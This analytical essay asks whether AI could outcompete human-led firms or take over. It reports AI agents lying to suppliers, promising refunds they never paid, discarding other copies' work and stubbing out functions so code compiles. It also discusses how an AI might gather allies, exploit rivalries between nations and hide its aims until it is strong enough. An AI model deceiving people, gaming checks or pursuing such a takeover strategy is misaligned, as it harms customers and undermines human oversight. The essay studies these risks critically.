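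Edelman answered that for the essay's conclusion to fail, the second problem would have to occur almost every time. If only some tools were disloyal, people could use the others. He also expected companies to take care, because a disloyal AI would harm its owner, as a dishonest accountant does. The reader agreed that occasional disloyalty would be much less dangerous, but said people might not be able to tell which tools were disloyal. Another reader compared the problem to climate change, where most of the damage falls on people other than the polluter. Edelman said this objection would be convincing if the comparison held, but he was very uncertain whether it did.

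Kosoy argued that even a loyal tool needs a clear task, and that "prevent our enemies from hacking us" is hard to define. Barak replied that security experts already catalogue and score weaknesses in software, so a person can ask an AI to find and repair them. Kosoy granted that hacking was a poor example, but thought her point was much stronger for defences against biological attack, where nobody can list every weakness or prove that a defence works.

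### Revising the plan every week

Frequent correction can take the place of a long-term forecast, as with the pinball magnet, but the argument from long horizons also assumes that long-term success requires one. Suppose demand for a company's product drifts at random, typically by 2% a week. Over five years, the drift adds up to about 32%, so a company that fixed its output today would typically be that far off at the end. Without forecasting demand five years ahead, a company that adjusts its output every week is typically about 2% off, and one that adjusts every day is about 0.8% off.

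An AI chief executive could aim for a distant goal and choose each week's actions by how well the last ones worked. Its advantage would come from noticing changes earlier and responding better. It therefore doesn't need years of hidden, unexplained moves, a strategy Barak and Edelman consider implausible.

Frequent revision helps less when a decision is hard to undo, such as how high to build a dam, or when its results arrive late. A drug company may wait ten years to learn whether it chose the right molecule. Until then, its executives must rely on early signs, such as the results of a small trial, which may look good even if the drug later fails.

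The human-led firm can also revise its plan every week with AI advisers. So the reply removes a reason to think an AI would plan badly, but it does not show that the AI has an advantage. Any advantage depends on how much the human at the top slows the firm down or makes its decisions worse.

Suppose a project takes 45 weeks of staff work and 5 weeks of decisions by the chief executive, and AI can do either kind of work 100 times faster than people. A firm run entirely by AI finishes in half a week. A firm that uses AI for the staff work but keeps a human chief executive needs about five and a half weeks, or 11 times as long, and spends almost all of that time waiting for the chief executive's decisions. Now suppose both firms must also wait 50 weeks for builders, customers and regulators. The human-led firm then takes only about 10% longer. A human leader is therefore a serious handicap in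 a fast conflict between computer systems, but only a slight one in a business that depends on construction or public approval.

People could reduce the delay by letting their AI advisers make more of the decisions. One reader asked how easily this could leave the AI in charge, with the human playing only a minor role. The firm loses little by delegating if the advisers are loyal, but if they aren't, the human-led firm has lost the contest without the people running it noticing.

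Another reader argued that an AI without an advantage in long-term planning would choose a short plan, such as breaking into as many computers as possible before anyone could react. Barak and Edelman answered that people would have equally good short-term tools for defence, but their answer holds only if people have those tools in time.

### AI agents in charge of small shops

Serious experiments with AI-run businesses began in 2025. In February, Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for several months. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock. The human baseline was one person who played once and finished with $844.

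The model was less reliable than its average suggests. In its worst run, Claude sold nothing and finished with $476. Every model Andon Labs tested had runs that went wrong, often because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and then never recovered. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. A lack of memory did not seem to cause the failures, since they were not clearly linked to when the model's memory filled up.

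A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, followed in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or fail to deliver. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, well ahead of earlier models. Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, though this figure is a calculation and not a human player's result. Claude also promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. It had instructions to do whatever it took to make money. A real company that behaved this way for years would risk lawsuits and the loss of its suppliers.

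Real customers have been harder to handle than simulated ones. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a time claimed to be a person wearing a blazer.

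In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools mostly ended the losses. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper, but found it much less useful than a rule that made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI chief executive granted about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. When The Wall Street Journal tried a similar system in its newsroom, reporters used forged company documents to take control of it. The system gave away much of its stock, including a games console, and lost more than $1,000.

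These failures show that the models of 2025 were poor managers when people tried to exploit them, but that is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would by definition manage better. The successes are also weak evidence about strategy. The operator of a vending machine sees its sales every day and can correct a wrong price the next morning. An agent can do well by making the same few decisions carefully for a year, without having to choose a market or commit money to a product that will take five years to develop.

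None of these tests included Barak and Edelman's human-led firm either. In a direct test, two groups of companies would have the same money and the same AI staff, but people would lead one group and AI would lead the other. Even this test might take a long time to produce an answer. Suppose luck typically moves a company's annual growth by 20 percentage points, and an AI chief executive raises it from 5% to 7%. Researchers would need about 800 company-years of results from each group before the difference in average growth was twice its typical random error. Yet after thirty years, a company that grew at 7% would be about three-quarters larger than one that grew at 5%.

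## Translating a large program in eleven days

A computer can test a translated program within hours, which is too little time for anyone to judge a ten-year company strategy. Every translator also faces the same limit on correctness. Once their programs do exactly what the old one did, one translator can outdo another only in something else, such as speed.

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used an AI model to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026), Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers using Zig must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) rejects many of these mistakes.

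Sumner has a stake in the story. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company's coding tool, Claude Code, also runs on Bun.

### How Sumner organised the work

Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once.

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, and other copies listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
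2. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. The copies translated the rest. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another made the corrections.
4. They fixed about 16,000 errors that the compiler reported.
5. They ran Bun's tests and repaired whatever failed.

At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, 535,496 lines would take about seven hours. None of this code worked at first. According to the newsletter writer Gergely in *The Pulse*, writing the code took about two days, and working through the compiler errors and tests took more than five.

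Two minutes into the main run, some copies issued commands that shelved or discarded other copies' unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. In both cases he changed the instructions and let the work continue. He had not foreseen either problem, but he was watching closely enough to correct both with little effort.

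### How close the translation came to correct

Bun's developers had written its tests in a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the tests make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May, cites critics who say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, and a changed test doesn't necessarily hide a fault. For example, one test expected an error from data with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version could read the data.

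The translation passed the tests but still introduced faults. By July Sumner knew of 19, all of which his team had repaired. One was a placeholder number that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. Another came from a Zig command and a Rust command that look alike. The Rust command is left out of the released program, along with any instruction inside it, so some web pages stopped updating properly during development.

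Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks why anyone should rely on tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) also attributes the new version's small gain in speed to a technique that Zig already supported. He is right that tests only sample a program's behaviour. But the reviewing copies could also compare each file with the original, and a bug that both versions share is not a translation error. Kelley admits that Sumner succeeded and that he had not thought the technology could do this.

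Some problems may take longer to appear. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a fault report from the week of the merge, which found that code marked as safe could still refer to memory after its contents were gone. Rust is supposed to prevent this. Liu (2026), a developer, expects the translation to work in the short term but worries about the engineer who will one day have to trace a rare fault through code that no person has fully read.

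The evidence from use is better. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding Rust file names inside the installed program. The cloud company Prisma ran a script that had exposed a memory leak on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system stopped it, while the Rust version stayed below about 120 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. Prisma now sells a service built on the Rust version, so it too has an interest in the result.

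### How long people would have needed

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. Anthropic benefits if this estimate is too high. As a check, the table gives the number of lines each engineer would have to translate, test and repair per day, assuming 225 working days a year.

| Finished lines per engineer per day | Time for three engineers | Compared with 11 days |
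|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 year | 33 times as long |
| 400 | 2 years | 66 times as long |
| 200 | 4 years | about 130 times as long |

Sumner's estimate corresponds to the first row. Translating line by line is quicker than writing new software, but 800 working lines a day is still a demanding pace, so his estimate probably doesn't understate how fast people can work. A larger team could have finished sooner, though its members would have spent more time coordinating.

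Most of the lead in calendar time came from running many copies day and night, since the individual copies were not obviously faster than engineers. If all 64 copies had run for the full 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours, compared with 5,400 for the engineers in the first row and 21,000 for those in the last. The actual total was lower because the copies were sometimes idle.

The saving in money was much smaller. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, which Gergely compares to one American engineer's annual base salary. On that basis, the translation cost about a third as much as the three engineers. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) suspects that the figure leaves out test servers and a lot of later work. His total of nearly $800,000 by late July is a guess, but if it is close, the AI saved time but no money.

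### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, argued in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper bound. In posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, not a tower that can always grow taller. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", where further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that individual people are not quite at the bound.

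A translation can be no better than correct. By July the Rust version was probably close to that limit, and a careful human translation would probably have come close too, but it would have taken a year or more instead of 11 days. A limit on quality therefore leaves room for a very large lead in speed. Chollet can accept this, because he lists speed, working memory and perfect recall as separate advantages of machines.

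His word "marginal" is harder to defend, because a slight gain in accuracy can remove most of the errors, as in the 100-step plan. Raising a translator's accuracy on Bun's 1,448 files from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, reduces the number of faulty files from about 14 to one or two.

Chollet also argues that people can get most of the machine's advantages through tools. He is right about this task only if AI itself counts as a tool. Sumner finished the translation in 11 days with AI, but before AI he had considered it out of the question, even though he had tools such as compilers, search engines and automatic tests.

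To gain the speed, Sumner also had to give up reading every line himself. The translation added about a million lines, and at 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 2,000 hours, more than a working year, to read them all. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied on the tests and the reviewing copies for the rest.

The copies had less of an advantage in memory than Chollet's list suggests. Each could hold only part of the project in its working memory, so they relied on the written guide and the list of data lifetimes, much as a human team relies on documents. They still had an advantage over a human team, because a new copy could absorb the guide in moments and start work.

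### Copying, speed and diffuse patterns

Smith answered Chollet in July 2026. He thinks people may already be close to the limit in some kinds of thinking, such as drawing conclusions from sparse data, and had suggested this a year earlier. He gives three reasons why AI could transform the economy anyway.

The first is copying. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, whereas a company can run more AI agents by building more data centres. The Bun translation is good evidence that copying helps, because 64 copies of one model did work that would have taken three people a year. But the job was unusually easy to divide, since the 1,448 files already existed and a copy could translate one without waiting for most of the others. Copying would have helped less if the 64 copies had needed to agree on a single design.

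Smith's second reason is that AI can process data quickly enough to recover knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody can fully explain how Zeiss does this, because hundreds of employees each know different small tricks. He suggests that a firm refining rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, could record everything its workers and machines do. An AI could then propose many small changes, and the firm could keep the ones that work. This would weaken a protection that companies and countries now rely on, since rivals cannot steal a technique that exists only in workers' habits.

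The third reason is what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but usable by a machine. His main example is language, because AI models write fluently although linguists never reduced conversation to simple rules. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes also fit the description. Smith hopes that turbulence, plasma and economies have similar regularities, but this is a guess, and some of these systems may be mostly chaotic.

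If cloud laws are common, they are a problem for Chollet's argument. Smith points out that people working together must put what they know into words their colleagues can follow. A pattern spread over a million measurements can't be explained that way, so a larger team with better notebooks would still miss it. The machine would then give better answers than the team, as well as faster ones.

### Contact with reality

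Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that superintelligence has already arrived and has been surprisingly incremental. Current models do not yet outperform the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so experience with them is weak evidence about a system that would. Sosin's explanation is more useful. He thinks people know scattered facts about the world, and reasoning fills the gaps between them. This works very well in coding and mathematics, where the gaps are regular and answers are easy to check. It works badly in most complex systems, where he writes that the limit is "contact with reality", because better reasoning does not produce new facts.

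The Bun translation belongs to Sosin's easy category. Contact with reality meant running a test, which took minutes and cost little, and the copies could do it as often as needed. The 19 faults also support his argument, because the tests missed them and they were found only after the merge. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer whom Gergely quotes, similarly finds the model best at hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

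However, better reasoning can reduce the amount of contact needed. Suppose one of 1,024 changes has broken a program and each test takes a day. Removing the changes one at a time will take about 512 days on average, while testing half of the remaining changes each day will find the faulty one in ten. No reasoner, however intelligent, can be sure of finding it with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, so Sosin is right that there is a limit. But with the same access to reality, the first method takes on average more than fifty times as long as the second.

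Programmers have used this halving method for decades, so an AI would have no advantage over them in this example. It could have a large advantage in fields where people still choose experiments badly. At Smith's rare-earth refinery, the AI could pick promising changes and learn more from each result, but every trial would still occupy the plant for as long as the chemistry takes.

### More code, few more releases

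Bun's ordinary users got a stable Rust version on 20 August, 98 days after the merge in May. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* reports that Sumner first announced it for 7 July and then postponed it several times. The release announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), lists many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues, so the team did not spend all 98 days checking the translation.

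Meanwhile, unfinished work piled up. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which someone must accept before it becomes part of the program. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's AI account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. He estimates that each automatic check takes 40 minutes, so checking all 2,475 one after another would take more than two months. By mid-August, Piirainen counted over 5,000 open requests of all kinds. Some may not be worth accepting, but a person or a program still has to decide which.

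Studies of many developers show the same gap. He et al. found that 802 developers made 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. Pull requests measure how much code people propose, not how much reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. If coding takes up a share *s* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

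1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. A 180% rise means that *k* is 2.8. For releases to rise by only 30%, *s* must be about 36%. Even if coding then took no time at all, releases could rise by only about 56%. This is a rough illustration, because 180% is the highest of the study's figures and developers may put more into each release than before. Downloads have a further limit, which is the time people have for trying new software.

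Smith quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames such frictions, including governance, for AI's small effect on the economy so far. Chollet's bound would also explain a small effect. The Bun project supports Teslo's explanation over Chollet's, at least for software, because the translation itself was much faster and most of the delay came afterwards.

### When waiting cancels the lead

The same calculation can compare the AI translation with the human one, if both need 98 days between the merge and a stable release. In the table, the human team takes a year to translate, so it needs 463 days in total.

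| AI translation | Time from merge to release | Total | Lead over the human team's 463 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 98 days | 109 days | 4.2 times faster |
| 1 day | 98 days | 99 days | 4.7 times faster |
| 11 days | 49 days | 60 days | 7.7 times faster |

A 33-fold lead in translation shrinks to about a fourfold lead in the finished product. Halving the 98-day wait would help more than making the translation another eleven times faster. The human team might also need less than 98 days, because its members would know their own code, and this would shrink the lead further.

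The AI still finishes 354 days before the human team, though, whether there is no wait for release, a 98-day wait or a three-year wait. If the contest rewards whoever is first, a wait that both sides face after the work does not help the slower side. A wait cancels the lead completely only when it runs alongside the work. If a new medical device needs a three-year trial and its software can be written during the trial, the AI firm and the human firm both launch after three years, even though the AI firm had its software ready in 11 days.

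If each trial leads to a new design, a firm that redesigns in 11 days saves most of a year in every round, so its head start grows. Speed also makes some decisions easier to reverse. Sumner says that until recently, a project like Bun could not undo its choice of programming language. Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. His estimate leaves out the 98 days, but a choice that takes four months to reverse still requires less foresight than one that takes years.

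Even with quality capped, a superintelligence could still work faster, run more copies of itself and use more data at once. These advantages are greatest in work that it can check itself and put to use without asking anyone. They matter little when both sides have equally fast tools, or when its next step must wait for a slow experiment, construction or people's consent.

Approval requirements delay only the people who have to follow them. Suppose an attacker and a defender have equally good AI and both find the same software flaw on Monday. The attacker can exploit it on Tuesday. The defender can write a fix the same day, but if the fix takes a month to test and install, users stay exposed until then.

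## Small forces that conquered empires

An AI that tried to seize power would probably begin with some computers, perhaps some stolen money, and no army, while its opponents would hold nearly all the world's wealth and weapons. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, argued that such an AI might succeed without the godlike abilities it would need to be stronger than everyone else combined. He describes three European commanders of the early 16th century who defeated far larger powers, usually with no more than about a thousand of their own soldiers.

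### Three conquests

The table gives Kokotajlo's figures and the advantages he claims for each commander.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | Ports controlling trade in the Indian Ocean |
| European force | about 500 men, 13 horses, a few cannon | 168 men | usually about 1,000 men |
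| Time | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572, with the capital taken early on | 1506–1513 |
| Weapons and ships | Steel armour, horses and gunpowder, all new to Mexico | The same, all new to Peru | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon |
| Experience | Earlier Spanish conquests, such as the Canary Islands | Cortés's example | A century of Portuguese fort-building and attacks on African ports |
| Knowledge of the other side | Little more than rumours | Better, but with many gaps | Better, but with many gaps |

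Sources differ slightly on the numbers. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook, lists Cortés's force as 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon.

The Aztec emperor let Cortés into his capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. In mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and assembled a coalition. When the final assault began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The city fell that August.

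Pizarro invited the Inca emperor to a meeting, killed his attendants and captured him. He used the emperor's authority for months before having him killed, then took the capital, Cusco, with the help of Inca generals. Manco Inca, Pizarro's puppet ruler, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cusco. The Spaniards also fought one another, and did not complete the conquest until 1572.

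Afonso aimed to hold a few strategic ports and shut others out of the trade. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success. That year he failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and goods from India continued to reach Egypt by that route.

Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for these victories but not enough. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving, and he doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they learned from experience. They knew when they could break a promise, while their opponents often misjudged the Europeans.

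In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* later that year, Kokotajlo described conquest as a process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror can begin with one small victory, gain allies from it and use them in the next battle, so he never has to defeat everyone at once.

### Germs, allies and forgotten failures

The most familiar objection is that smallpox helped the Spaniards. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, the epidemic in Tenochtitlan killed thousands and contributed as much to the city's fall as weapons and strategy did. It also killed the emperor who had succeeded Cortés's hostage and driven the Spaniards out. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

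Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, when his campaign was already well advanced. It also struck Cortés's allies, and the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard. He thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos. If disease was essential, he says, the lesson is that a moderate lead combined with general disruption can let a tiny group dominate a large region.

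This reply is only partly convincing. The epidemic hit both coalitions, but most adult Spaniards were immune, so it strengthened their position among their allies as well as against the Aztecs. An AI would be immune to every human disease, so a plague could strengthen its position in the same way. But it might depend on people the plague would kill, such as those who run its power stations.

The Spaniards' reliance on allies is a more serious problem for the story that a tiny force conquered an empire. In the final assault, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army on their own side. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader drew on the historian Matthew Restall to point out that indigenous peoples were divided and wanted allies against one another, especially against the strongest local power. To Tlaxcala, Cortés was a useful recruit in an existing conflict. After the victory, the Spaniards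 ruled largely through local elites and existing systems of tribute, and direct control took much longer to establish.

Kokotajlo can accept most of this, since winning allies is central to his own explanation. But the case is then evidence that a small force can take control of a large opposition, not that it can overpower an empire alone. The five hundred men joined opponents of the empire who already had soldiers, food and reasons to fight, and ended up in charge of them. For anyone who expects to use a powerful AI against a rival, the allies' later subordination is the more worrying part of the comparison.

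When asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He does not count them as failed conquests, because there were no other empires there on the scale of the Aztecs and Incas. But local resistance did defeat some expeditions. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Maya warriors in Yucatán killed about half of a Spanish party of roughly a hundred men, and its commander died of his wounds. The last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697.

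Kokotajlo also argues that he did not cherry-pick his examples. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. This is some evidence of a pattern, but he searched for another success rather than a representative sample of attempts. The commanders also used similar weapons, and Pizarro copied Cortés, so the three cases are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

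Kokotajlo claims only that small forces occasionally conquer empires. If one serious attempt in ten succeeded, that would still be often enough to worry about. The failed attempts matter more to anyone who uses the conquests to estimate how likely an AI would be to succeed.

### How much of the advantage was intelligence?

Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' diplomatic skill to experience and guesses that an AI's superior intelligence might bring the same benefits. The conquests cannot support this guess, because nothing in them suggests that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or Incas, and Kokotajlo does not claim that they were.

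It could be right, because a more intelligent agent can learn more from the same history, and an AI trained on human writing would know far more about people than Cortés knew about Mexico. But reading about conquest wouldn't give an AI practice at it, and people can read the same history. Atahualpa, the Inca emperor, had no comparable record of European invaders seizing rulers at meetings, whereas people have been discussing AI takeovers for decades.

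Kokotajlo adds that if the Europeans had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less. This does strengthen the conclusion that small forces can win, but it weakens the comparison with superintelligence. If cunning contributed less, the victories depended more on weapons, disease and local politics, and an AI would not have these advantages just because it was intelligent.

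The Europeans were also often divided. Cortés defied his superiors, Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves, and Afonso lost his post because his rivals schemed against him. Kokotajlo infers that AIs could conquer the world while competing with one another. That may be a fair inference, but the Europeans' opponents were divided too, and a united Mexico might have destroyed a quarrelling Spanish force.

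### From relative strength to a chance of winning

Economists use contest success functions to describe how the strength of two sides affects their chances in a war, a lawsuit or an election. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls it the ratio form. If the two sides have strengths *A* and *B*, the first side's chance of winning is

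*p* = *A*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*).

The exponent *m* measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) calls it the decisiveness parameter. When *m* is close to zero, the result is almost a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, however small its lead.

A side's strength depends on both its skill and its resources, and in the simplest model it is the product of the two. The table shows the results for a side that is 10% more skilful than its rival and for one that is 3.3 times as skilful.

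| Skill compared with rival | Resources compared with rival | Strength ratio | Chance of winning, *m* = 1 | Chance of winning, *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | equal | 1.1 | 52% | 87% |
| 1.1 | one-third | 0.37 | 27% | about 1 in 500 million |
| 3.3 | one-third | 1.1 | 52% | 87% |

In a decisive contest, a side with a 10% lead in strength is therefore very likely to win, but decisiveness does not favour skill in itself. A more skilful side with only a third of its opponent's resources is likely to lose, and its chances fall further as the contest becomes more decisive. The handicap games in chess showed a similar trade-off between skill and material, such as knights and rooks.

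A shortage of resources matters less if skill can reduce it. Suppose the skilful side starts with one unit of resources against three and persuades the owners of a third of its rival's resources to change sides. Each side now has two units. At a decisiveness of 20, the skilful side's chance of winning rises from 1 in 500 million to 87%, although its skill hasn't changed. Persuading an opponent's supporters to defect is especially valuable because it also weakens the opponent. The same is true when people win back an AI's human allies.

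Whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on how the contest works. If two sides play many independent rounds and the winner is whoever wins most of them, a 52% chance in each round becomes an 87% chance overall after about 560 rounds. But an expedition that cannot survive a single defeat, with the same 52% chance in each battle, would win five in a row only about 4% of the time. Cortés survived his defeat in 1520 because he had somewhere to retreat to.

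Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, depends on the gap between the two sides' strengths:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*B* − *A*))).

*k* plays the role of *m*. With *k* = 0.04, a side with 110 units against 100 has a 60% chance of winning, and one with 1,100 against 1,000 has a 98% chance. The ratio form gives the same chance in both cases. A side that commits nothing against 100 units has about a 2% chance in the difference form but none in the ratio form.

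Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits open battlefields, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness, while the difference form suits conflicts in which the weaker side can hide, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. Manco Inca's retreat into the mountains, where his successors held out until 1572, fits the difference form. In a conflict between people and a hostile AI, either side might also find places to hide.

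The difference form also allows one side to submit without fighting. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units, and the second does best by committing none, which still leaves it about 7% of the prize. A conqueror who leaves something to the defeated may therefore meet less resistance, while people who expected an AI to take everything would have more reason to fight.

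### What battles show about skill and numbers

Lanchester's square law, which dates from the First World War, describes battles in which every soldier can fire at the enemy throughout. Each army then loses men at a rate proportional to the size of the other army. An army outnumbered three to one needs soldiers nine times as effective to match its opponent. If Cortés's first 500 men had fought 80,000 warriors in this way, each Spaniard would have needed to be about 25,600 times as effective as an opponent.

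Nobody thinks they were. His allies made the two sides much closer in size, and a modest edge in weapons or tactics can matter a great deal when armies are nearly equal. Fighting in narrow places also helps a small force, because most of the enemy cannot join in. If losses follow Lanchester's linear law instead, an army with a third of the soldiers needs to be only three times as effective.

Studies of real battles suggest that skill matters a great deal. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reviews work by Rotte and Schmidt, who used a database of battles since 1600 to estimate how much each advantage raised the attacker's chance of success.

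| Advantage | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Better leadership | 45 |
| Better morale | 27 |
| Better information about the enemy | 26 |
| Better logistics | 20 |
| Surprise | 14 |
| One more attacker per defender | 5 |

Better technology had no clear effect, perhaps because the armies in most of these battles had similar weapons. The historians who rated leadership and morale also knew who had won, so they may have rated the winners too highly. Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias was not severe. But most of the battles were between armies of broadly comparable size, so we cannot infer from them how a brilliant commander would do with a thousandth of the enemy's resources.

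Skill in battle can also fail to win a war. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) describes retired American colonel Trevor Dupuy's study of 81 engagements between German and Allied forces in 1943 and 1944. Dupuy concluded that the Germans consistently fought more effectively. Germany still lost to a coalition with far more people, fuel and factories.

### Intelligence and power

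Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction in general terms. They argue that power, rather than intelligence, is the important property in judging AI's effects, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". In their view, people have gained power mainly through technology, and intelligence is too poorly defined to place species or machines on a single scale. They also count tool use as part of human intelligence, so they compare AI with people using AI.

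The AI Futures Project replies by citing a partly humorous 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar arguments to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure, even though size can be hard to define. A long, thin snake, for example, is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could be so far ahead of people that disputes about definitions would hardly matter.

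This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't address the point about power. A jumbo jet cannot go anywhere without fuel, a runway and permission to take off. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be powerful still has to explain how it would get its equivalents of these.

Elsewhere in the same reply, the AI Futures Project suggests that people will provide them. It expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, and considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. An AI that advises officials or writes military software gains access without having to break in. In his conquistador essay, Kokotajlo similarly imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the victors' advisers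 are the real rulers.

Such access is not yet power, because people can monitor an adviser, restrict what it may do, or dismiss it. Atahualpa's captors held him hostage and had armed men in the room, while an adviser may have only the trust of those it advises. The sceptic's argument that intelligence is not the same as power is therefore strong for an AI that people keep isolated, but weaker for one they have put in charge of their work.

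### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the opposite case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. This requires much more than the ability to win a single conflict, and it counts all of the leader's assets, not just its intelligence.

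Bostrom lists six abilities that could help an intelligent AI become dominant: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. Most of them are ways to gain resources, allies or access. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI could be good at recruiting allies, but they did not test whether it could keep those allies through a war. Even a superintelligence with all six might be unable to build weapons without factories, or to recruit people who had already united against it.

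The comparison with Mexico is least certain for that last possibility. Many of the Aztecs' neighbours saw the Aztecs as the greater threat, so they helped the Spanish, who later ruled them. An AI might benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China in the same way, by making itself useful to one or both. But if it revealed its aims too early, it could give them a reason to cooperate against it, and it would then face nearly all the world's resources instead of half.

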